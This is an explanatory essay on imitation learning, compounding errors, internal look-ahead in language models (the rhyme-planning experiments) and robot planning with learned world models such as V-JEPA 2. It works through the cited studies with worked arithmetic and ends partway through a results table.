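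Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what follows. Someone watching an expert should update their beliefs by

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is there because an expert's choice depends on θ. A system that chose a without knowing θ has to leave that factor out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a), from causal theory, means that action a was set independently of its usual causes. The system may learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it acted.

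Ortega and colleagues tried both rules on a row of five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert, who knows which lever is best, pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the system starts by giving each lever a 20% chance of being the best, then pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. The first rule gives lever 3 a weight of 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.03 and the other four a combined weight of 4 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.06, so the probability that lever 3 is best rises to 33% after a failure. The corrected rule gives weights of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 and 4 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.60, so the probability drops to 8%.

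With the first rule, the system settled on a bad lever in two of three runs of twenty pulls. In one of those two, it pulled lever 3 nineteen times and won only five times overall. With the corrected rule, it tried more levers, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly pulling the best one. These six runs are only an illustration, but their results agree with the calculation.

The cart at the bridge also used its own first turn as evidence. This did no harm because the turn was a clue only to where the traveller wanted to go. It would do harm if the travellers had turned right only on days when they had heard that the harbour road was dry, because a cart that turned right by chance would then predict a dry road whether or not it was dry.

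Ortega and colleagues train the correction into a network by letting it act, asking the expert what they would have done in its place, and training the network on the answer. Recorded demonstrations aren't enough in general, because once the network does something the expert didn't do, the record no longer shows what would have happened next. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), when the demonstrator knows something the imitator can't see, methods that learn the corrected policy still need a simulator or a demonstrator who can answer questions. But the problem is often small in practice. If the system's observations soon reveal the hidden fact, as when the fast-food assistant can read the menu, its false conclusions have little effect.

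### Ninety-nine per cent, a hundred times

A more familiar objection concerns length. If each step is right with probability 0.99, a hundred steps are all right with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37,

and a thousand with probability 0.00004. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has used this argument against language models, which produce their text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The arithmetic is correct. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists what it assumes: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and the system can't repair them.

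Even on these assumptions, the limit on task length rises with accuracy per step. A system with accuracy p per step has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete. A bigger predictor could therefore be much better at completing long tasks without any new ability to plan.

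The assumption about repair matters most. *Faith and Fate* (2023), which argues that errors do build up in language models, also covers the case in which a system that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability c at each step. If ε is the error rate, the chance of being on track then approaches

c / (c + ε)

instead of zero. With ε = 0.01 and c = 0.1, this is 0.1 / 0.11 = 91%, whether the task has a hundred steps or a million. With c = 0.01 it is 50%. A cook who forgets the salt can add it later, but a cook who burns the only fish can't repair the mistake, so c depends on the task as well as on the system.

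Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, dispute the assumption that every step carries the same risk. They cite a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If only those tokens carry a 1% risk, the chance of getting through a hundred tokens without an error is 0.99⁹ = 91%. If the share stays at 9% as the text gets longer, success still decays exponentially, but about eleven times more slowly. Their stronger conclusion, that success need not decay exponentially, depends on their hypothesis that the number of these tokens grows more slowly than the text.

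### Drifting away from the demonstrations

The calculation with independent errors leaves out how a network's actions affect what it sees next. If a network trained on a careful driver's recordings steers slightly too far to the right, the camera shows the edge of the road from an angle that those recordings never included, so the next error is more likely and probably larger.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's loss can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains why with the example of a learner that errs with probability ε per step and never recovers from its first error. If that error comes at step t, the learner loses the H − t + 1 steps from t onward, so its expected loss is at most about εH². For ε = 0.001, it loses on average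 about 5 steps out of 100 and about 19 out of 200. If it recovered immediately after each error, it would lose 0.1 and 0.2 steps.

One remedy for drift is to let the network act while an expert labels each situation it reaches with the right action. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced this method as DAgger and tested it on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. Ortega and colleagues point out that their training method resembles DAgger but serves another purpose. Drift lessens as the network's predictions improve, but self-delusion remains no matter how good they get, as long as the expert knows something the network doesn't.

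For a long time, the square of the horizon looked like the price of learning from recordings alone. Foster and colleagues showed that it often isn't. The logarithmic loss of a whole demonstration is

−Σ ln π(a | s) = −ln Π π(a | s),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability of getting every step right. Minimising it therefore fits whole sequences. Let n be the number of demonstrations, N the number of policies that the learner chooses between, and R the largest total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average total falls short of the demonstrator's by at most

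8R × ln(2N/δ) / n.

With R = 1, N = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and n = 1,000, the limit is 8 × 10.6 / 1,000 = 0.085. The limit doesn't depend on the horizon, so it is the same for ten steps and for ten thousand. A longer task still needs higher accuracy at each step, as in the arithmetic of 0.99¹⁰⁰, but a longer demonstration also contains more steps to learn from.

The result holds only if the policies available to the learner include the demonstrator's own and the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation. The learner must also use the same connections at every step, so that practice at one step improves the others, and total reward must stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If every step can earn a separate reward, the loss grows in proportion to the task's length. If every step can earn a separate reward and the demonstrator also acts partly at random, the number of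 demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks needed no more demonstrations than short ones, but the results for language were more mixed.

Robots present another problem, because motor commands are continuous quantities and a learner will never match the demonstrator's exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that if an imitator's commands are a smooth and fixed function of the situation, the error can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a system that settles down by itself after a push. In a test system built to be hard, sending no commands eventually gave smaller errors than any learned policy. This is a worst case, as the walking robot suggests. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations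 help to avoid it, and so do policies that predict several actions at a time.

Most robot policies now predict such *chunks* of actions. This helps because a fresh error doesn't immediately influence the next command. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a policy that decides at every step, but from an *older* observation, gets the same benefit, so the benefit doesn't come from making fewer decisions. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) finds that compounding errors have a large effect with only 100 demonstrations. With more, they matter less than the fact that demonstrators act partly on things they remember, which the robot's current camera image doesn't show.

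### Robots that fold shirts and pack suitcases

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a policy of this kind. Its builders recorded more than 100,000 hours of people doing everyday tasks with hand-held grippers. Another model generated a description of how the scene changed in each short clip, and the policy learned to predict the movements from the camera image and the description. It then trained on about 10,000 more hours of data, mostly from real robots, with ordinary instructions in place of the descriptions.

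The company varied the amount of gripper data and tested the robots in unfamiliar homes on four tasks, including putting away shoes and tidying a sofa. The robots succeeded 26% of the time without any of that data, 53% with 2,500 hours of it and 75% with 20,000 hours. Doubling the size of the network raised this to 79%. After an average of less than ten hours of demonstrations per task, the policy also succeeded in 75% of attempts at four new tasks, including loading laundry and refilling a printer. An earlier model called π0.5 succeeded in 40%. A video shows a robot moving around a room for more than ten minutes as it packs a suitcase.

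So scale helps imitators act over longer stretches. But results from RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks, show that it helps less when no demonstrator has shown the robot the order of the steps. The policy succeeded in 80% of basic tasks, 57% of longer tasks that it had trained on, and 32% of longer tasks that it had to put together from familiar parts. If the two sets of longer tasks are about equally long, accumulated errors don't explain the drop from 57% to 32%. Still, the 32% was an improvement on the previous best result of 15%.

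In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) revive the idea of asking a policy for a good result. They train a robot policy on failures and clumsy attempts as well as good demonstrations, and include in its prompt the length of the attempt, a quality grade from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. The operator then asks for fast work of quality 5 without mistakes. This may work here because a grade for how well a robot folded a shirt probably depends less on luck than a gambler's winnings do. The prompt can also include the next subtask and a picture of how the scene should look shortly.

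Without task-specific training, the policy folded laundry, made espresso and built boxes as well as specialist models trained with reinforcement learning. But its training data included recordings of agents trained by reinforcement, so it was predicting what those agents had learned from reward, which makes the result weaker evidence for imitation than it seems. The policy also folded T-shirts on a type of robot, although the training data had no recordings of that type of robot folding. The Decoder, a news site, reports a success rate of 80%, about the same as experienced operators achieved on their first try with that robot.

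### Doing better than the people in the data

An imitator can outperform all its demonstrators. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a network to predict moves from records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the records. The reason lies in how the program picks a move. It can make likely moves even likelier by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, where T, the *temperature*, is below 1. Suppose 60% of players find the best move in a position, while the others are spread evenly over four different mistakes. At T = 1 the program also finds it 60% of the time. At T = 0.5 it does so with probability

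0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 90%.

The players make different mistakes, which largely cancel out, as in a vote. But if 60% of the players fall into the same trap, a lower temperature makes the program fall into it more often.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill denoising" and add two other ways to surpass the demonstrators. In skill selection, a model follows whichever expert is strong on the current task, much as a chess player might use one person's openings and another's endgames. In skill generalisation, it combines what different experts know to do something that none of them could. All three depend on varied demonstrators.

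Combining parts of different records is the hardest of these for a network that acts by predicting. Suppose some travellers walk from the village to the bridge and give up, while others start at the bridge and reach the harbour. A planner can join the two halves. So can a reinforcement learner that estimates values, because value spreads back from the harbour to the village, as it did from the monkey's juice to the light. But a network asked to get from the village to the harbour has no example to follow, because no traveller in the records made the whole trip. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that even unlimited data of this kind doesn't solve the problem in general. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls this problem the central limitation of Decision Transformers, though it also describes variants designed to overcome it.

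A network may still produce the right combination because the parts resemble something it has seen, as the Xiaomi policy did in a third of the unfamiliar kitchen tasks. Ai and colleagues also got their robot to do a new task, loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, by having a person talk it through the steps. The person told the robot the order in which to make movements it had already learned. The researchers could then train a second policy to give those instructions, so that the robot could do the task alone.

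## Whether next-token training produces look-ahead

Predicting what people write is easier for a network that works out what they are planning. The LessWrong post *tracing the thoughts of a large language model* gives an example from a researcher who studies Anthropic's language model Claude. Asked what you call a person who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To predict "An" instead of "A", it helps to have worked out that "astronomer" comes next. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "an" begins 15% of such answers. A network that uses only this frequency has a loss of −ln 0.15 = 1.90 on "An". A network that has already worked out the noun might give "An" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. Training a network to reduce its loss on one word can therefore favour working out a later word in advance.

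The same applies over longer stretches of text. A poet who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to fit, so a reader who guesses the ending can predict those words better.

Training on whole passages adds another incentive to look ahead. Most language models are *transformers*, networks that do a fixed amount of computation at each token and keep the intermediate results, called *hidden states*, for later positions to read. Because the training loss is the sum of the losses on all the tokens, backpropagation can trace a poor prediction at the fortieth token back to the hidden states at the tenth. Demski's argument doesn't rule this out, because the path from the later prediction to the earlier hidden states runs inside the network.

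Next-token training rewards preparation that makes the rest of the text easier to predict. Because the dataset is fixed, though, training does not reward the network for writing something that is easier to continue.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a hidden state can contain information about later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the network computes something because it will help with later tokens, even though it doesn't help with the next one. *Breadcrumbs* are results that the network needs for the next token and that also turn out to help with later ones. For example, a reader who sees that a character has taken out two plates can guess that two forks will follow, and the same fact is a breadcrumb because it later helps to predict a visitor. Working out who the visitor is while the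 next word is still "forks" would be pre-caching.

To tell them apart, Wu and colleagues trained pairs of networks on the same data. In each pair, one network learned normally, while for the other they blocked every correction from a later loss to an earlier hidden state. This *myopic* network could still read its earlier hidden states, but training had shaped each of them only for its own next prediction. The difference in loss between the two networks measures how much pre-caching helps.

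They first built a task that requires preparing for later positions. The network receives a random number x at each position and usually has to repeat it. Occasionally it has to give the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, which is hard for a small network to compute in one go but easy if it has already computed each sine. When the sum was due at 30% of positions, the normal network had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one had an error of 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The normal network still computed the sines in advance when the sum was due at only 1% of positions, although any given sine then had a 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% chance of never being needed.

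The difference was much smaller on ordinary language. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network that couldn't read earlier positions at all scored 5.33. Reading them lowered the loss by 2.05, and all but 0.12 of that gain was available without pre-caching. The benefit of pre-caching grew with size in the Pythia models, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. However, the passages were only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't detect preparation for text further ahead than that.

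*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation. A transformer uses the same connections at every position, so a computation learned for one position also runs at others where it has no immediate use. Finding a future word in a hidden state is thus weak evidence that the network computed it for later use, and it doesn't show that the network will use it. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and check how the output changes.

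### The rabbit at the end of the line

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model out of 30 million *features*, patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as a particular word. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

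When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. The line no longer made a comparison with "like a" and instead called the hunger "a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a line ending in "green". These changes worked only when the researchers made them at the line break. Across 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. For example, after a line about the moon's gentle light, it wrote about a meadow's "verdant green" instead of a peaceful night.

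The model wrote towards whichever word was active, so it planned in the sense of choosing early steps for a late effect. When the researchers directly replaced the target word, the model changed the words leading up to it to suit the new target. The plan extended to the end of one line. It is unclear how common such plans are, because the team found planned words in only about half of the poems and chose its case studies from those where its methods worked.

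The result also leaves open whether learning to predict text is enough to produce look-ahead, because Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Haiku further after that stage.

### Do base models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including base models. They averaged the hidden states at the end of lines rhyming with "pain", subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at a single token of a new poem. In nearly all the models, this changed the rhyme about as often as the model rhymed unaided. For example, one model would have written that a brick house stood for years, enduring "every trick", but with the change it wrote "sun and rain" instead.

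To check whether the rest of the line led up to the rhyme, the team removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Larger models and models with *instruction tuning* (further training to follow requests) did better. Base models, which lack this tuning, also showed the effect, so prediction can produce at least some planning of this kind.

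Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard and found less planning in the Qwen-3 models. They tested most of these models after instruction tuning. To count as planning, a model's representation of a later word had to both cause the model to write that word and shape the words before it. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the largest they could intervene on, they switched the rhyme about 40% of the time. But the new second line made the new rhyme no more likely than the old line had. The model seemed to start the line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end, it took the rhyming sound from the first line.

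The same models could plan one word ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", features for "accountant" were active in the 14-billion-parameter model, and it wrote "an". Suppressing those features made "an" less likely. Smaller models often failed at such tasks even when they could produce the correct later word, and wrote things like "there are 1 dog". Base models were slightly better than tuned ones at choosing between "a" and "an", but worse at choosing between "is" and "are" when the choice depended on arithmetic.

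*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) helps explain why the studies disagree. Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break in large models from three families. When they replaced that hidden state with one from a poem with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly ever switched, because they kept using the last word of the first line to determine the rhyme. Maar and colleagues likewise found that changes at the line break worked well only in two Gemma models, in both their base and tuned versions. Size alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model stores its plan in advance.

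Planning can also vary from task to task within one model. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no sign that it had chosen "habit" before reaching the end of the line. On short programming problems, the tuned model planned in 13 cases and improvised in 11, and they couldn't classify another 36. In one case, which required sorting pairs by their second element, the model wrote a comma because it was about to specify the element's position. Without the features for that position, it closed the bracket instead.

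The base version solved all 11 of the improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. It often had a plan, but sometimes the wrong one. In a problem about a number sequence, it planned for both the right formula and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong plan led it to the right answer. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning without creating it. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but their conclusion agrees with the results on rhymes in base models.

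### How far ahead the plans reach

In ordinary text, the hidden states contain little information about distant words. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers to predict later tokens from these states, and the classifiers did no better than guessing common words when predicting eight tokens ahead. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tests models that write out their reasoning step by step. For the next two tokens, the classifier's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time. The models showed longer foresight only in tasks whose reasoning follows a regular pattern.

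How far ahead a model looks depends on its training task as well as on the model. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on an artificial grammar mostly held information about the next few tokens, while those trained to find paths held information about much later steps.

These figures may understate how far ahead a model plans, because a test for exact words would miss a plan that doesn't specify them. A speaker who knows where an argument is going, for example, usually couldn't name the eighth word from now.

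### The one decision that matters

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task in which next-token training fails to produce look-ahead at all. Several paths lead out from a starting point without crossing, and the network has to find the one that ends at a given goal. Take a graph with two paths:

4 → 9 → 2 → 6

4 → 1 → 8 → 3

The network receives the links in a scrambled order, along with the start (4) and the goal (6). It should answer 4, 9, 2, 6. A person would probably work backwards from the goal: 2 leads to 6, 9 leads to 2, and 4 leads to 9.

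During training, the network receives the correct earlier tokens at each step, whatever it would have written itself. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*.

| Answer so far | Next token | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | Work back from the goal |
| 4, 9 | 2 | Find the link that starts at 9 |
| 4, 9, 2 | 6 | Find the link that starts at 2 |

Only the first choice requires looking ahead. The network quickly learns to make the other choices by looking up links. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do sums but was picking up cues from its trainer.

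The shortcut also makes the first choice harder to learn. If the network had to predict 2 and 6 from the graph alone, training on each would help it learn part of the backward route. Once it can look them up, it can learn the route only from its error on the first choice, which is right only if every backward step is right. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, and getting four of the five steps right does not lower the loss.

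The networks trained on 200,000 graphs until they fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, choosing correctly about half the time with two paths and a fifth of the time with five. The result was the same for transformers, including a GPT-2 already trained on text, and for Mamba, a network of a different design. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks almost always followed that path to its end, even if it led away from the goal. They failed by choosing the wrong first step, rather than by accumulating errors along the way, as an imitator does when it drifts off course.

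Later losses encourage a model to prepare when the later tokens are hard to predict without preparation. A small network could hardly compute the sum of sines without preparing for it, whereas the later tokens in the path task were easy to predict anyway. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the same problem limits planning in language models. If a model fails to foresee "accountant" and predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict. They suggest that a model might face more pressure to plan if it had to continue from its own mistakes, as it does in some forms of reinforcement learning.

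### Training backwards, or on several tokens at once

Bachmann and Nagarajan confirmed their explanation by changing the order of the answer. When the network had to write 6, 2, 9, 4, every step was a simple lookup, and even networks with no previous training learned the task.

They also tried a form of *multi-token prediction*, replacing the correct earlier tokens with blanks so that the network had to predict several future tokens without seeing the ones in between. This removed the shortcut, but in most cases it made the task too hard for the networks to fit even the training graphs. On some of the easier graphs, they did learn to find the right path, including its first step. One network became accurate on the later tokens first, as if it had discovered the backward route for itself. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method didn't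 work consistently, but counts its successes as further evidence that teacher forcing is to blame.

Training a model to predict one token at a time doesn't always prevent look-ahead, even in path-finding. *Internal Planning in Language Models* compares models trained this way with models trained to predict several tokens at once, and finds that both held a good deal of information about later steps on long paths.

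A model can also avoid the hard choice by writing out its working first. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical results showing that next-token training can teach otherwise unlearnable problems if the training text includes the intermediate steps before the answer. In the example, a network that first wrote "6, 2, 9, 4" as working could then read off the answer. This requires training text in which people, or another system, have written the steps in a helpful order.

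For open-ended writing, Bachmann and Nagarajan offer a conjecture that they admit is hard to test. Suppose a novel presents a conflict, then a character's past, then a resolution that depends on that past. The novelist had to decide on the past before writing the conflict. A network can learn to deduce the resolution from the text before it, and then the resolution no longer helps it learn how the novelist planned the rest. They expect such a network to write arbitrary conflicts and then force a resolution.

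The experiments on rhymes count against a strong version of this idea, because base models did learn to prepare for some later words. Ordinary language may make this easier because it has many simple cases where looking one word ahead helps, such as choosing "an" before "astronomer", while the path task has no simpler cases to learn from first.

### A network that looks ahead at chess

Look-ahead can reach much further in a network trained on chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that suggests moves without searching through variations. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's hidden states with 92% accuracy. Changing the network's activity on the squares of those future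 moves had an unusually large effect on its current move.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered alternative lines, though this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that look-ahead doesn't always decide the move, because other learned tendencies can override it.

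Leela's network also learns by prediction, but its training data comes from a planner. The program plays against itself, using the network together with an explicit search through possible moves, and the network then learns to predict which moves the search ranked highest and who won. The search is designed to find winning moves, so the data already reflects that goal. The network also has to predict each move from the position alone, without seeing the moves that follow, so it can't use the shortcut from the path task, where most of the answer was already in the input.

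This makes Leela good evidence that training a network to predict a planner's choices can lead it to look ahead internally. It is weaker evidence about networks trained on ordinary text, because people rarely plan seven steps ahead for each word they write.

### Planning a sentence and wanting a result

The plans in these language models are plans for text. The "rabbit" features represented a word, and the plan succeeded once the model wrote it. The word had to rhyme with the first line, which the researchers supplied.

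Suppose a model writing a tenant's letter about a broken boiler selects "by Friday" before it begins the sentence. This is look-ahead within the sentence, but it doesn't show that anything in the model depends on whether the boiler gets repaired. The desire for a repair may belong to the tenant in the letter rather than to the model.

If a model's output operates tools, a coherent series of messages can still become a coherent series of actions, whether or not the model has the goal those actions serve. The plan can extend beyond the few words of look-ahead that researchers have found in hidden states, because the model can write it down. For example, a model arranging a boiler repair can write "call the plumber, then confirm the date, then tell the tenant" at the start and reread that list at every later step.

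## Planning with a learned world model

When a language model arranges a boiler repair, one network both predicts and plans. Many robotics researchers separate the two jobs. They train a world model to predict the results of a robot's movements, then connect it to a planner that receives a goal from outside, so the source of the goal is clear. The planner compares predicted futures before the robot moves, which allows late consequences to influence early actions. It is less clear how far ahead this works, and whether a better predictor makes a better planner.

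Meta's *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known example. Its developers first trained an *encoder*, a network that turns an image or video into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. They hid parts of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and had the system predict the embeddings of the hidden parts. Predicting embeddings instead of pixels lets the system ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

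They then froze the encoder and trained a second network on just under 62 hours of video of a robot arm that people operated by remote control. This network learned to predict the next embedding from the current one and a movement of the robot's hand, which makes it a world model. The recordings included both failures and successes, and the researchers used no rewards or task descriptions.

This kind of training has a weakness that resembles the dark room. If the encoder gives every image the same embedding, the next embedding is perfectly predictable and the prediction error falls to zero, but the planner can't tell one image from another. To prevent this *collapse*, V-JEPA 2 is trained to match its predictions to the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a penalty to the loss when the embeddings aren't spread out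 in a bell curve. Both world models therefore need a little more than prediction error to learn anything useful.

### From a picture of the goal to a movement

A person gives the robot a task by supplying a picture of how the scene should look at the end. The system then works as follows.

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into embeddings.
2. The planner draws a large number of possible action sequences at random.
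3. The world model predicts the embedding that each sequence would lead to.
4. The planner scores each sequence by how far its predicted embedding is from that of the goal picture.
5. It keeps the best few sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this for several rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action or the first few, takes a new image, and starts again.

If ẑ_H is the predicted embedding after H actions and z_g is the embedding of the goal picture, the planner looks for the actions with the lowest

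cost = ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖.

Suppose the hand has to move 10 centimetres to the right, and the planner starts with five random moves: 6 and 1 centimetres to the left, and 3, 5 and 9 to the right. These would leave the hand 16, 11, 7, 5 and 1 centimetres from the goal. The planner keeps the best two, whose average is 7 centimetres to the right, and draws its next five moves from around that average. With V-JEPA 2, the planner drew 800 candidate moves in each of ten rounds. It took 16 seconds to evaluate these 8,000 predicted outcomes and choose one movement of at most about 13 centimetres.

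The cost resembles a prediction error, but it compares the prediction with the desired outcome, so the robot should lower it by choosing a different action instead of correcting the prediction. Training the world model to lower the cost would ruin the model, because it would learn to predict success whatever the robot did. The goal picture plays the same role as the preferred outcomes in expected free energy.

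Like the chess program, the system adapts to a new goal without retraining, but somebody would have to update the world model if the robot's movements began to have different effects.

### How much the pictures contribute

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each lab. They compared it with Octo, an imitation policy they had trained further on the same collection of robot recordings.

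| Task | V-JEPA 2 with a planner | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the hand to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup / a box | 65% / 25% | 15% / 0% |
| Move while holding a cup / a box | 75% / 75% | 15% / 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup / a box | 80% / 65% | 15% / 10% |

This is a good result for so little robot data, although twenty attempts per figure are too few to read much into small differences. (Picking up a cup and placing it somewhere apparently went better than just grasping it.)

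For the pick-and-place tasks, however, the researchers gave the planner three goal pictures: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. The planner worked towards the first for four steps, the second for ten and the third for four. In at least one of the labs, it planned only one action ahead.

With only the last picture, such a short-sighted planner would probably never fetch the cup. Suppose the picture shows the cup on a plate with the hand above it, and the cup is now at the other end of the table. Moving the hand towards the cup makes the scene look less like the picture, so the planner would send the hand straight to the plate. Like the car in the valley, the robot has to move away from its goal first. Whoever chose the extra pictures had already worked out the order of the steps. The pictures split the task into three parts, and within each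 part a good movement usually brings the scene closer to the next picture.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026), a successor to V-JEPA 2, trained world models with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 kinds of robot, and gave the planner only a picture of the final state, with no intermediate pictures. With the largest model, a real robot arm succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping an object, 50% at lifting one, and 27% at picking one up and placing it. The imitation policy π0.5, which received written instructions instead of a picture, succeeded in 53% of attempts at pick-and-place, but only 5% at grasping and none at lifting. Differences in training and instructions make this comparison rough. The comparison with V-JEPA 2 is also rough, but the drop from its 80% and 65% to 27% suggests that the intermediate pictures had helped considerably.

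Even a single picture of a goal takes some effort to make. Zholus and colleagues recorded theirs by running the robot through a programmed movement and positioning the object by hand, so they had to bring about something like the goal themselves before they could set it for the robot.

How the encoder represents a scene can matter as much as the amount of training. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes a system whose embeddings represent separate objects. On a set of robot-arm tasks with goals given as pictures, the system succeeded 86.1% of the time, compared with 35.2% for Meta's updated V-JEPA 2.1. Replacing only V-JEPA 2.1's predictor raised its success rate to 58.3%, so better predictions accounted for some of the difference.

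### Correcting an imagined movement

GLean, a method from the roboticist Jun Tani's laboratory, is closer to predictive processing because it uses the same kind of error correction to learn the world model and to find the plan. *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference* (Matsumoto and Tani, 2020) describes the method. Its network predicts a whole sequence of sensations, including the robot's joint angles, from a set of hidden variables. Setting these variables selects one course of movement from the range the robot has practised.

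During training, the procedure compares the predicted sequence with a recorded one, then adjusts both the network's connections and the hidden variables to reduce the difference. To plan, it starts with a desired final observation and adjusts only the hidden variables until the predicted sequence ends with that observation. A separate controller then moves each joint to its predicted angle, much as a reflex does in active inference.

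In GLean, the network first simulates the whole movement internally, so backpropagation can carry a mismatch at the end of the sequence back to the variables at the beginning. This gets around Demski's argument that training can't trace a late error back to an early action through the outside world.

GLean also avoids a common problem with world models that accept any motor command. A planner may choose commands whose effects the model never learned, because the model wrongly predicts that they will work. GLean searches among movements like those the robot has practised, and in Matsumoto and Tani's simulations it planned better than a conventional model. This restriction probably makes it harder to find movements unlike those in the training data.

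The procedure must be given a desired observation to start from. In T-GLean, a later version, the goal can also be a process, such as moving around an object, but somebody still has to specify it.

### When the better predictor was the worse planner

Maes and colleagues trained LeWorldModel without rewards. It is small enough to train on one graphics processor in a few hours, and it can plan in under a second. On several simulated tasks, it did about as well as much larger systems. Maes and colleagues acknowledge that it can plan only over short horizons.

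In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (August 2026), Singh, an independent researcher, tried to reproduce the results of Maes and colleagues on their simplest task, TwoRoom, in which a dot has to reach a position in one of two rooms joined by a door. Singh compared the model that Maes and colleagues had released with two others, one trained before and one after Singh corrected mistakes in preparing the data. Each test started from a frame in a recording, and the goal was the dot's position 25 or 100 frames later.

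The table gives each model's one-step prediction error, scaled so that 1 is the error from assuming nothing moves. The planner had 50 steps to reach each goal. The last column gives the average final distance from the far goals, in an arena about 192 units across.

| World model | One-step error | Near goals reached | Far goals reached | Final distance from far goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 40.5 |
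| Model released by Maes and colleagues | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 122.5 |
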